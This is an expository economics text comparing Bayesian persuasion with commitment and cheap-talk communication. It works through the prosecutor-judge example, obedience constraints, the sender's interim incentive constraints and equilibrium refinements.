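# Replacing committed persuasion with cheap talk: obedient recommendations and the sender's incentive constraints

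## Persuasion with commitment and cheap talk compared

A sender-receiver game models advice between two people who may want different things. The sender has or controls information relevant to a decision, and the receiver makes that decision, which affects them both. Economists use these games to study courts, lobbying, advertising, school grades and financial disclosure. There are two standard versions. In cheap talk, the sender learns the facts and then says whatever he likes. His message does not itself affect his payoff, and the receiver cannot check it. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for releasing information before learning the facts, and the receiver knows the rule.

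The cheap-talk model goes back to Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, although Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey had independently circulated a similar game the year before. The version with commitment came much later. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a sender can often have a large influence on a fully rational receiver, even though she knows that he designed the information to suit himself. This result depends heavily on commitment, which many real advisers lack, so it matters whether a sender could get the same result through cheap talk.

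### The parts of the game

The *state* ω is the fact that matters for the decision, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a product works. It comes from a finite set, and the sender and receiver share a *prior* p(ω) that gives every state positive probability. The receiver gets a message m from the sender, then ends the game by choosing an action a from a finite set. The sender's payoff is v(a, ω) and the receiver's is u(a, ω). Neither payoff depends directly on the message, and there are always enough messages that their number doesn't limit what the sender can communicate.

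A *signal policy* π gives the probability π(m | ω) of each message in each state. A receiver who knows the policy and hears m updates by Bayes' rule to the *posterior*

μ(ω | m) = p(ω) π(m | ω) / Σ p(ω′) π(m | ω′),

where the sum runs over all states ω′. If we weight each posterior by how often its message occurs, the posteriors average out to the prior. A sender can therefore make the receiver more confident on some occasions only by making her less confident on others. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit: for any finite set of posteriors with the right average, some policy produces them.

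The receiver's strategy, ρ(a | m), gives the probability that she takes action a after message m. She can randomize, but in the simplest cases she takes one action after each message.

### Who moves when

With commitment, the sender chooses and announces a policy π before anyone knows the state. The state is then drawn, and π generates a message from it. The receiver, who has seen both the policy and the message, forms her posterior and acts. The sender makes no decisions after the state is drawn, so he cannot replace an unwelcome message with a better one.

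In cheap talk, chance first determines the state. The sender sees the state and picks a message, and the receiver acts after seeing only the message. As in persuasion with commitment, the sender's strategy is a probability π(m | ω) for each message in each state. But the receiver doesn't observe this strategy and has to infer it. The sender isn't committed to it either, so he can deviate from what the receiver expects.

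Kamenica and Gentzkow call the sender's commitment a strong assumption, then list settings where it roughly holds. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy. Major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. Some of these senders know the state and follow a disclosure rule, while others design a test and learn only its result. This difference doesn't affect a committed sender's payoff, because the message follows the policy in either case. Without commitment, what the sender knows matters a good deal, and in the standard cheap-talk game he knows the state.

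### Equilibrium in the two games

A *cheap-talk equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, breaks this into three conditions:

- In every state, each message that the sender uses with positive probability gives him the highest expected payoff available, taking the receiver's responses as fixed.
- After every message, each action that the receiver takes with positive probability maximizes her expected payoff under her posterior.
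- After every message in use, her posterior comes from Bayes' rule applied to the sender's actual strategy.

Nash equilibrium and the more demanding perfect Bayesian equilibrium yield exactly the same outcomes in cheap talk, as Kamenica and Lin (2025) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver should believe after a message that is never sent in equilibrium, and in many games the choice of those beliefs changes the results. In cheap talk, however, the receiver can treat an unused message as if it were one of the used ones, so the sender gains nothing by sending it.

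With commitment, only the receiver faces an incentive constraint after the sender announces a policy. She must respond optimally to that policy, and the sender picks the policy that serves him best subject to this constraint. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is indifferent between actions takes the one the sender prefers. The sender's highest payoff under commitment is the *persuasion payoff*, and his highest payoff in any cheap-talk equilibrium is the *cheap-talk payoff*. The *value of commitment* is the difference between the two.

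That gap is never negative. For any pair of strategies the sender's expected payoff is

V(π, ρ) = Σ p(ω) π(m | ω) ρ(a | m) v(a, ω),

summed over states, messages and actions. The persuasion payoff is the maximum of V over all pairs in which the receiver is playing a best response. The cheap-talk payoff is the maximum of the same V over pairs in which both players are. Every pair of the second sort is also of the first sort, and a maximum cannot rise when the set shrinks. In more concrete terms, a committed sender can always take his strategy from the best cheap-talk equilibrium and announce it as his policy. The receiver's posteriors stay as they were, her old responses are still optimal, and he earns at least what he earned before. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the bound also holds for other forms of communication, including those in which lying is costly or the sender can show evidence.

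### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example, also from Kamenica and Gentzkow, has two states and two actions. A defendant is guilty or innocent, and a judge convicts or acquits. The judge gets 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both put the prior probability of guilt at 0.3.

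If the judge hears nothing, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor commits to full disclosure, she convicts the guilty 30% and nobody else. He can do better by committing to a policy that mixes some of the innocent in with the guilty:

- When the defendant is guilty, the message is always "guilty".
- When the defendant is innocent, the message is "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7.

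The sender then sends "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of these messages concern guilty defendants, so the judge's posterior is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. After "innocent" her posterior is 0 and she acquits. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows the policy and knows that 70% of defendants are innocent.

No policy does better. Let C be the overall probability that the judge convicts. She convicts only at posteriors of 0.5 or more, so at least half of the defendants she convicts are guilty. Only a fraction 0.3 of defendants are guilty, so C/2 ≤ 0.3 and C is at most 0.6. The same argument gives a ceiling of 2p for any prior p below one half.

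The convention that the judge convicts when indifferent, at 0.5, ensures that an optimal policy exists and changes little else. If the judge acquitted when indifferent, the prosecutor would have to include slightly fewer of the innocent in the recommendation to convict. He could then get as close to 60% as he liked but never reach it, so no policy would be optimal.

Without commitment, the prosecutor can say whatever he likes once he knows whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose the judge expects him to follow the 3/7 policy and responds as before. When the defendant is innocent, the policy requires him to say "innocent" four times out of seven. But saying "innocent" leads to an acquittal and a payoff of 0, while saying "guilty" leads to a conviction and a payoff of 1, so he always says "guilty." Because he now says this about every defendant, the judge's posterior after hearing it is the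 prior of 0.3, and she acquits. It is then an equilibrium for the prosecutor always to say "guilty" and the judge always to acquit.

With cheap talk, the judge acquits in every equilibrium. Let q(m) be the probability that she convicts after message m. The prosecutor wants a conviction in both states, so he sends only messages with the highest q, and every message in use must have the same q. If that common q were above zero, the judge's posterior would have to be at least 0.5 after every message in use. But the posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so q is zero. The wording may vary between equilibria, since a prosecutor whom the judge ignores has no reason to prefer any particular phrase.

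| Situation | Judge convicts | Judge decides justly |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 70% |
| Commitment to full disclosure | 30% | 100% |
| Commitment to the optimal policy | 60% | 70% |
| Cheap talk | 0% | 70% |

The value of commitment to the prosecutor is therefore 0.6, his entire payoff from persuasion. The judge loses nothing when he cannot commit. He designed the optimal policy to leave her no better off than with no information, so she decides justly 70% of the time under it, the same as when she acquits everyone.

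Cheap talk fails the prosecutor because he wants the same thing in every state. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the field, states more generally that if all sender types rank the receiver's actions the same way, without ties, the receiver takes only one action in equilibrium. This is right when she responds to each message with a single action. There are exceptions when she can randomize among three or more actions, including one of Wolitzky's examples. With only two actions, as in the courtroom, randomizing does not help the sender.

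Commitment does not always help the sender. Kamenica and Lin run the same example with a prior of 0.7. The judge then convicts everybody by default, so the prosecutor gets his ideal payoff with or without commitment and has no need to tell her anything. Commitment is also worthless when the two players have identical payoffs, because the sender wants to report the state truthfully and the receiver is right to believe him.

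### Babbling

Even with identical payoffs, truthful reporting is only one possible equilibrium. Suppose the receiver ignores the message and takes the action that is best under the prior. The message then doesn't affect the sender's payoff, so he can choose it without regard to the state. If he does, it carries no information, and the receiver is right to ignore it. This is the *babbling equilibrium*, and Sobel gives the same construction for cheap-talk games in general.

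The sender's cheap-talk payoff is at least his babbling payoff and at most his commitment payoff. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, defines the babbling payoff as the sender's expected payoff from the receiver's best action under the prior, with ties broken in the sender's favour. In the courtroom example, babbling and cheap talk both give the sender 0, while commitment gives him 0.6. If the prior is 0.7 instead, all three payoffs are equal.

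A committed sender does not face this problem. His announced policy settles what each message means, so a receiver who has seen it would be making a mistake if she ignored an informative message. In cheap talk, the meaning of a message depends on how the sender uses it, which depends on how he expects the receiver to take it. Any claim that cheap talk can match commitment is therefore a claim about *some* equilibrium. It could hold for every equilibrium only if giving no information was already optimal under commitment, as Kamenica and Lin observe. Defining the cheap-talk payoff as a maximum means assuming that the players reach the equilibrium the sender likes best.

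### What it means to implement a policy

Suppose that a committed sender has an optimal policy and the receiver a best response to it. What would it take for cheap talk to give the same result? The natural object to compare is the joint distribution of states and actions, which Geffner writes, in slightly different notation, as

x(ω, a) = p(ω) Σ π(m | ω) ρ(a | m),

with the sum running over messages. It records how often each action occurs in each state. Under the prosecutor's optimal policy it puts 0.3 on convicting the guilty, 0.3 on convicting the innocent and 0.4 on acquitting the innocent. Under cheap talk it puts 0.3 on acquitting the guilty and 0.7 on acquitting the innocent. To *implement* a policy by cheap talk is to find a cheap-talk equilibrium with the same x that the policy produces under commitment.

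The messages no longer appear in x, so an equilibrium may use different messages from the original policy, or fewer of them, and still implement it. We can therefore rename each message after the action that follows it. The sender then recommends an action, and the receiver takes it provided that doing so is in her interest given the recommendation (the condition of *obedience*). In cheap talk the sender must also be willing, in each state, to make the recommendation that the policy assigns to that state.

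A weaker aim is to match only the sender's payoff. Since both players' expected payoffs follow from x, an equilibrium that implements an optimal policy also gives the sender his persuasion payoff. The converse can fail, because two quite different outcomes may give the sender the same payoff. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, distinguish outcomes from payoffs by defining an outcome as a map from states to probabilities of actions and then computing the payoffs it yields.

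Commitment can be worth nothing to the sender even when cheap talk cannot implement one of his optimal policies. In an example that uses illustrative payoffs from Kamenica and Gentzkow, the state ω is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the action a can be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver's payoff is −(a − ω)², so she sets a equal to her posterior probability that the state is 1. The sender's payoff is a. Because posteriors average to the prior, every policy earns him 1/2 on average, so full disclosure is optimal. Cheap talk cannot implement full disclosure, because a sender in state 0 would claim that the state is 1. Under babbling, the receiver chooses 1/2, which gives the sender the same expected payoff as commitment. The receiver's expected payoff, however, is −1/4 under babbling, compared with 0 under full disclosure.

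## Replacing signals with recommended actions the receiver will follow

A committed sender can use as many messages as he likes and give them any meaning, so he has endless policies to compare. But he need only consider policies that recommend actions the receiver wants to take, because he can achieve with them whatever he can achieve with a more elaborate policy.

### Merging messages

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this by merging messages. Take any policy π, and suppose for now that the receiver responds to each message with a single action. For each action a, let M(a) be the set of messages after which she takes a. The sender replaces all the messages in M(a) with one message, "take a". He now recommends a in each state exactly as often as the receiver used to take it in that state. If she follows his recommendations, the joint distribution x(ω, a) stays the same, and so do both players'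 payoffs.

We still have to show that she wants to follow them. Under the old policy, a was her best action after every message m in M(a). For any other action b, therefore,

Σ μ(ω | m) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over states. By Bayes' rule, each posterior μ(ω | m) is p(ω) π(m | ω) divided by the overall probability of m. Multiplying the inequality by that probability gives

Σ p(ω) π(m | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0.

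There is one such inequality for each message in M(a). When we add them up, the weights p(ω) π(m | ω) sum to x(ω, a), the joint probability of the state and the action. The total is

Σ x(ω, a) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0.

This is the *obedience inequality* for a against b. It means that a receiver who hears "take a", and knows how the sender makes his recommendations, expects to do at least as well with a as with b.

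Suppose a prosecutor commits to an investigation that can produce a confession, a witness or nothing. As before, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Posterior of guilt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | convicts |
| Witness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | convicts |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | acquits |

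If the prosecutor merges the first two results into "convict", the judge receives this recommendation with probability 0.3 when combined with guilt and 0.2 when combined with innocence. Her posterior probability of guilt is then 0.6, so she still convicts. She can no longer tell a confession from a witness, but that distinction never affected her verdict.

The argument also works if the receiver randomizes after some messages. The sender then randomizes for her and recommends a in state ω with probability Σ π(m | ω) ρ(a | m). Since she randomizes only among actions that are optimal for her, we can multiply each inequality by ρ(a | m) before summing over messages. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) uses a related reduction in a model where an undecided court convicts some defendants and acquits others.

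The proof relies on the receiver maximizing expected utility. If action a is best for her at two different beliefs, it is also best at any average of the two, so she will still take it when she can't tell which of the two messages she would have received. Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, show that when the receiver's choice depends only on her posterior, recommendations are enough if and only if the beliefs at which each action is optimal form a convex set, meaning a set that contains every average of its members. A receiver who valued certainty for its own sake could violate this condition. She might take one action whenever she was sure of the state, whatever it was, and a different action when she was unsure. Merging the messages that made her sure would leave her unsure, and she would stop following the recommendation.

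### The linear program

The sender can now choose the joint probabilities x(ω, a) directly. His problem is to maximize

Σ x(ω, a) v(a, ω)

over all states and actions, subject to three conditions:

- For every state ω, the probabilities x(ω, a) add up over actions to the prior p(ω).
- For every pair of actions a and b, Σ x(ω, a) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0, summing over states.
- No x(ω, a) is negative.

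The sender can achieve any x that meets these conditions by committing to recommend a with probability x(ω, a)/p(ω) in state ω. The obedience inequalities guarantee that the receiver is willing to comply. The conditions therefore describe exactly the outcomes a committed sender can bring about, provided the receiver follows a recommendation when she is indifferent.

This is a linear program because the objective and constraints are linear in x. The posteriors are ratios, but we removed their denominators by multiplying through by the probability of each message. With ten states and four actions, the program has 40 unknowns and 12 obedience inequalities, and a computer can solve it easily. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size.

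The problem is simpler still when the receiver wants her action to be as close as possible to a numerical state, with a quadratic penalty for missing it, and the sender cares only about which action she takes. Vohra, Toikka and Vohra (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion: Reduced form approach*, rewrite this case so that the only unknowns are the overall probabilities of the actions. The worst-case solution time then depends on the number of actions but not the number of states. An optimal policy never needs more recommendations than there are states, so with two states, two recommendations are enough even if the receiver has a hundred actions.

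The obedience conditions also apply to games with several players. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) studies the outcomes that can arise when players may have information the analyst doesn't know about. A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* is a rule that recommends an action to each player, possibly depending on the state, and that every player is willing to obey. When there is no uncertainty about the state, it reduces to the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. With a single receiver who has no information of her own, the Bayes correlated equilibria are the outcomes that satisfy the obedience conditions above.

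In a later survey, *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) recommend solving such problems in two steps, first finding every obedient outcome and then picking the one the sender likes best. The first step doesn't involve the sender's preferences. With several receivers, the approach assumes that the sender can choose which equilibrium they play.

Their example is a government that wants a firm to invest. The firm gains 0.55 from investing in a good state and loses 1 in a bad state, and the two states are equally likely. The government's best policy is to recommend investment every time in the good state and 55% of the time in the bad one. The firm then invests 77.5% of the time, although it would never invest without information.

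Suppose the firm also has a private signal that is correct with probability q. Even if the government can see this signal and tailor its recommendation to it, the firm must be willing to obey whichever signal it received. A signal that is correct 60% of the time doesn't change what the government can achieve, because the firm would not invest based on that signal alone. Once q passes about 0.65, a good signal alone would lead the firm to invest, and the set of obedient outcomes starts to shrink. At q = 1, the firm knows the state and the government has no influence.

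### Solving it for the prosecutor

The courtroom problem has four joint probabilities, but we need only two variables because the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. Let g be the probability that the defendant is guilty and the prosecutor recommends conviction, and let i be the probability that the defendant is innocent and the prosecutor recommends conviction. The corresponding probabilities for recommending acquittal are 0.3 − g and 0.7 − i.

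The prosecutor wants to maximize g + i. Convicting instead of acquitting gains the judge 1 if the defendant is guilty and costs her 1 if he is innocent, so she obeys a recommendation to convict if

g − i ≥ 0.

She obeys a recommendation to acquit if

(0.7 − i) − (0.3 − g) ≥ 0, or i ≤ g + 0.4.

The second condition follows from the first, so it adds no further restriction on the prosecutor. The judge would acquit if she had no information, so if she is willing to convict when conviction is recommended, she must be willing to acquit when acquittal is recommended.

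The remaining conditions are 0 ≤ i ≤ g ≤ 0.3. The points (g, i) that satisfy them form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.3). At the first corner the judge acquits everyone, and at the second she convicts exactly the guilty. The third corner maximizes g + i, at 0.6. Dividing by the prior gives the policy from the previous section, which recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 of the innocent.

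At this solution the constraint on "convict" *binds* because g − i is zero, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The constraint on "acquit" has slack of 0.4, since every defendant the judge is told to acquit is innocent. The binding constraint limits the prosecutor's payoff. If the judge would tolerate an expected loss of up to ε from obeying "convict", i could rise to 0.3 + ε, and the prosecutor's payoff would also rise by ε.

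### Why the receiver usually ends up indifferent

The investigation with the confession and the witness shows why the obedience constraint tends to bind at the optimum. After the merger, "convict" covered 50% of all defendants, 30% who were guilty and 20% who were innocent, so the judge strictly preferred to obey. The prosecutor could therefore move innocent defendants making up another 10% of the total from "acquit" to "convict". This would raise the conviction rate to 60% and leave the judge indifferent.

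The same reasoning applies to any two recommendations, a and b, that the receiver strictly prefers to obey. If the policy sometimes recommends b in a state where the sender would rather have a, he gains by shifting a little of that probability from b to a, and a small enough shift leaves her willing to obey both. So if he would still like to make such a shift under an optimal policy, some obedience constraint must bind.

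Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version of this for finitely many actions. Except for knife-edge payoffs, if the sender benefits from persuasion and an optimal policy induces a posterior that gives every state positive probability, then the receiver is indifferent between at least two actions at that posterior. They also show that when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least in every state, she is certain that it is her best action. For example, the judge acquits only when she is sure the defendant is innocent.

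The obedience constraints don't always bind. With a prior of 0.7, the prosecutor recommends conviction for everyone, and the judge strictly prefers to obey. But Kamenica and Lin find that such cases are a minority when there are many states. They show that, for all payoffs outside a set of measure zero, commitment is valuable exactly when every optimal policy leaves the receiver indifferent at some posterior. As the number of states grows, the share of payoff combinations for which commitment is valuable approaches 3/4 with two actions and 26/27 with three.

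### Who decides ties

An optimal policy therefore usually depends on what the receiver does when she is indifferent. By convention, she does what the sender wants. This convention made little difference in the original courtroom example, where the prosecutor could get a conviction rate as close as he liked to 60% even if the judge acquitted when indifferent. That example doesn't show whether a sender can always do without the convention.

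Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, give a courtroom example in which a prosecutor can't use extra evidence of guilt to get the sentence he wants. The judge can acquit the defendant, sentence him to life in prison or sentence him to death. She considers the two sentences equally just for a guilty defendant and equally unjust for an innocent one, so she is indifferent between them whatever she believes about his guilt. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.25. If the judge breaks ties in his favour, he can get a life sentence for half of all defendants, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.5. If she breaks ties against him, the same policy gives him −0.5, and he does best by providing no information and getting 0.

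To study such cases, Lipnowski and colleagues drop the assumption about ties and consider every equilibrium of the game in which the sender publicly commits to a policy. The sender's equilibrium payoffs form an interval from the most he can guarantee himself, or get arbitrarily close to, when every tie goes against him, up to the persuasion payoff. In the example with two sentences, the interval runs from 0 to 0.5.

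They then ask when the interval shrinks to a single point. With finitely many states or actions and a prior that rules out no state, this happens if each action is the receiver's *unique* best choice at some belief. Suppose the optimal policy recommends a at a posterior where a ties with b. The sender can shift that posterior slightly towards a belief at which a is strictly best. Because expected utility is linear in beliefs, even a tiny shift breaks the tie in favour of a. The shifted posteriors may no longer average exactly to the prior, but the loss from correcting this vanishes as the shifts get smaller. The sender can thus get arbitrarily close to his persuasion payoff without relying on ties.

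Neither type of sentence meets the condition, since the judge never strictly prefers one to the other. But ties can matter even if no two actions are equivalent. In another of their examples, there are two equally likely states, and the receiver can accept or refuse something worth 1 to her in one state and 0 in the other. The sender loses 1 if she accepts. She is willing to refuse only if she is certain it is worthless, and even then she is indifferent. Full disclosure gives the sender −1/2 if she refuses in that case, but every policy gives him −1 if she accepts.

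Problems like these are rare when there are finitely many states and actions. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that for almost all receiver payoffs, the sender has only one equilibrium payoff, whatever the prior and his own preferences. They obtain a similar result for many models with a continuum of states or actions, provided that both are naturally ordered and the receiver wants higher actions in higher states.

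When the payoff is unique, the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour on path in every equilibrium, so this tie-breaking rule need not be assumed. In the original courtroom example, conviction is strictly best when guilt is certain and acquittal is strictly best when innocence is certain. The payoff is therefore unique, and the judge convicts at a posterior of 0.5 in every equilibrium. If the judge did not, the prosecutor would have no best policy.

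### What the program leaves out

The sender's payoff v appears only in the objective of the linear program, and every incentive constraint concerns the receiver. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitment assumption into three parts: the sender chooses a policy before the game begins, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then draws his messages from it as promised. A solution to the program gives the outcome when all three hold, but no constraint requires that the sender still want to keep his promise once he knows the state. The prosecutor would not want to keep it. The merging argument also relies on commitment, since it can fail in cheap talk when the receiver randomizes.

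## The constraints on a sender who already knows the state

A sender who already knows the state must be willing to make each recommendation, just as the receiver must be willing to follow it. We can write the sender's requirement as a second set of constraints alongside obedience.

Take an outcome x(ω, a), and let A* be the set of actions that the sender recommends with positive probability in at least one state. The *interim incentive constraint* is:

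if x(ω, a) > 0, then v(a, ω) ≥ v(b, ω) for every b in A*.

If the sender ever recommends a in state ω, he must like a at least as much in that state as any other action in A*. Economists call this constraint "interim" because it applies after the sender learns the state and before the receiver acts.

The prosecutor's optimal policy violates the constraint whenever it has him recommend an acquittal. The comparison also covers actions that the sender recommends only in other states. But a need not be the sender's favourite of all actions, because he can't get an action by deviating if no message leads the receiver to take it.

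### An adviser whom the investor can believe

An adviser knows whether an investment is good (G), mediocre (M) or bad (B). An investor knows only the prior probabilities, and she chooses whether to invest or wait. Waiting pays both of them 0. The adviser earns a fee if she invests but loses clients if the investment is bad, so investing pays them as follows:

| | G | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
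| Adviser's payoff | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Investor's payoff | 2 | −1 | −2 |

They disagree only about M. With no information, the investor would expect 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 from investing, so she would wait.

Suppose the adviser says "invest" in G and M and "wait" in B. The investor obeys "invest" because 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 > 0. She obeys "wait" because she then knows the state is B, where investing would give her −2. The adviser is also willing to follow this policy, because saying "invest" gets him 1 in G and M but −1 in B, while saying "wait" gets him 0 in every state.

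The adviser's expected payoff is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. He couldn't do better even with commitment, because the investor already takes his favourite action in every state. The investor's expected payoff is 0.3. She would get 0.6 if she knew the state and invested only in G, but the adviser won't help her tell G from M, because if he were supposed to say "wait" in M, he would say "invest" instead.

### When recommendations form an equilibrium

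The checks we have just made are enough in general. An outcome x arises in a cheap-talk equilibrium in which the receiver follows every recommendation in A* if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The probabilities x(ω, a) are nonnegative and add up over actions to the prior p(ω) in every state.
- Every obedience inequality holds.
- The interim incentive constraint holds.

Suppose first that we have such an equilibrium. The sender recommends some action in every state, so the first condition holds. The receiver takes a after hearing "take a", so a must be best for her under her posterior, and multiplying by the probability of the recommendation gives the obedience inequalities. If the third condition failed, then in some state ω the sender would sometimes recommend a although he preferred another action b in A*. He could say "take b" in those cases instead. The receiver sees neither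 the state nor his strategy, so she could not detect the change and would take b. His expected payoff would rise by x(ω, a)[v(b, ω) − v(a, ω)], which is positive, so his original strategy would not be a best response.

For the converse, suppose x meets all three conditions. The sender recommends a in state ω with probability x(ω, a)/p(ω). The receiver follows every recommendation in A* and treats any other message as a fixed recommendation a₀ in A*. Dividing each obedience inequality by the probability of the recommendation shows that her action is optimal under her posterior. She takes an action in A* whatever the sender says, and by the third condition he recommends, in each state, only actions that he likes best among those in A*. Neither player can therefore gain by deviating, and their strategies produce x.

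The result also covers equilibria in which the messages are not recommendations, as long as the receiver takes a single action after each message in use. Kamenica and Lin merge all the messages that lead to the same action, as in the previous section, and then also check the sender's incentives. The sender can induce exactly the same actions after merging as before, so he has no new reason to deviate.

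If the receiver randomizes, merging messages can destroy the equilibrium. Two messages may lead her to choose between the same two actions with different probabilities, and the sender's willingness to send each message may depend on those probabilities. Arieli and colleagues note that we therefore can't restrict attention to simple recommendations in cheap talk, although we can in persuasion. Wolitzky's lecture for MIT OpenCourseWare avoids this problem by using messages that each specify a probability distribution over actions.

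The interim constraint has this form because the sender can send any message in any state. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender who always wants the receiver to take a higher action, and whose messages may be vague but can't be false. The obedience condition there is the same as ours, but the sender only has to get at least as much in each state as he could by proving the state. Convicting exactly the guilty meets this condition and is an equilibrium outcome in that game, because a prosecutor can't prove that an innocent defendant is guilty. In cheap talk he can still claim it, so the same outcome is not an equilibrium outcome.

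### Messages that nobody sends

In the proof, the receiver treats an unexpected message as if it were one she expects. To see why she needs this freedom, suppose the adviser also sells a fund of his own, which would pay him 5 and cost the investor 1 in every state. If she obeyed even recommendations that he never makes in equilibrium, he would always tell her to buy the fund. Since buying it always loses her money, she can respond to "buy my fund" as she responds to "wait", and then he gains nothing by saying it.

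The same freedom explains why Nash and perfect Bayesian equilibrium give the same outcomes. Nash equilibrium does not restrict how the receiver responds to messages the sender never sends. Suppose the investor could also sue the adviser, at a cost of 10 to each of them, and threatens to do so if he says anything except "invest" or "wait". Nash equilibrium allows this threat because she never has to carry it out. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules it out because her response to every message must be optimal under some belief, and suing never is.

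However, the threat isn't needed to stop the adviser from deviating. If the investor instead responds to any unexpected message by waiting, with the same belief she holds after hearing "wait", her response is now optimal. The adviser can't gain from an unexpected message, since he could already get the same response by saying "wait". Play on the equilibrium path doesn't change.

We can repair any Nash equilibrium of a cheap-talk game in this way, and every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel solved their original model for Bayesian Nash equilibria. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) builds the point into its definition of equilibrium, which compares each message the sender uses only with other messages in use.

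We can even do away with unused messages. Sobel takes an equilibrium with an unused message m′ and picks a message m that is in use. Whenever the sender would have sent m, he now chooses between m and m′ with equal probability. Both messages then lead to the posterior that m originally produced, and the receiver responds to both in the same way. Once this is done for every unused message, none are left, so refinements that restrict the receiver's beliefs after unused messages can't eliminate any cheap-talk outcome.

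This works only because messages are free. In Michael Spence's model of the labour market, workers signal their ability by acquiring costly education. Suppose every worker gets the same degree in equilibrium. If employers treated a worker without the degree just like the others, workers would skip it. Employers must therefore treat the lack of a degree as a sign of low ability, and that belief may not be reasonable.

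Ignoring unused messages has a drawback when the players already share a language. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three reasons why cheap-talk games have many equilibria. First, the receiver could respond to unused messages in various ways. Second, the players could use different words for the same thing, as French and Polish speakers do. Neither of these changes which action the receiver takes in each state. Third, some equilibria convey more information than others, and this does change what she does.

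In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, Joseph Farrell assumes that the receiver understands an unexpected message and only has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose the sender claims that the state is in some set S. The claim is credible if he would gain from being believed in every state in S and in no other state. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no such claim is credible.

In the investment example, babbling is an equilibrium in which the investor always waits. Suppose the adviser unexpectedly says, "The state is G or M." If she believes him, she will invest, which gives him 1 in G and M but −1 in B. He wants her to believe the claim exactly when it is true, which gives her good reason to believe it, so babbling is not neologism-proof. The equilibrium in which she follows his advice is neologism-proof because he cannot gain any more.

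Farrell's test often excludes too much. Sobel notes that no equilibrium passes it in the leading examples of Crawford and Sobel's model. But the test has some experimental support. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games*, found that people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and that senders deviated from equilibria in ways that the credibility of an unused message predicted. Literal meaning can thus affect which equilibrium people reach, but the three conditions still determine which outcomes an equilibrium with an obedient receiver can produce.

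### Randomizing requires exact indifference

If a sender recommends both a and b with positive probability in the same state ω, the interim constraint requires him to like a at least as much as b and b at least as much as a, so v(a, ω) = v(b, ω). A sender without commitment will therefore randomize between two recommendations only if he is indifferent between them, while a committed sender can randomize whenever it benefits him.

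With two states, this rules out many outcomes. If there are two recommendations and each leaves the receiver unsure of the state, the sender must make both recommendations in both states, and so must be indifferent between them in each state. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) uses this argument to show that a sender with only partial information can achieve some outcomes that a sender who knows the state cannot.

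Kamenica and Lin show that for all payoffs outside a set of measure zero, there is no state in which the sender is indifferent between two actions. In an equilibrium with an obedient receiver, he then always recommends the action in A* that he likes best in the current state.

A* therefore determines the whole policy, which makes it easy to search for such equilibria when there are few actions. With ten states and four actions, there are over a million deterministic policies. But four actions have only 15 nonempty subsets, and each subset gives one policy to check for obedience. With two actions, there are three candidates. The sender can always recommend the first action, always recommend the second, or recommend whichever he prefers in each state.

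Babichenko and colleagues prove that, with two actions, the sender's best equilibrium is either babbling or one in which he always recommends the action he prefers and the receiver obeys. If he is indifferent in some state, he recommends whichever action the receiver prefers. The result holds even when the receiver can randomize.

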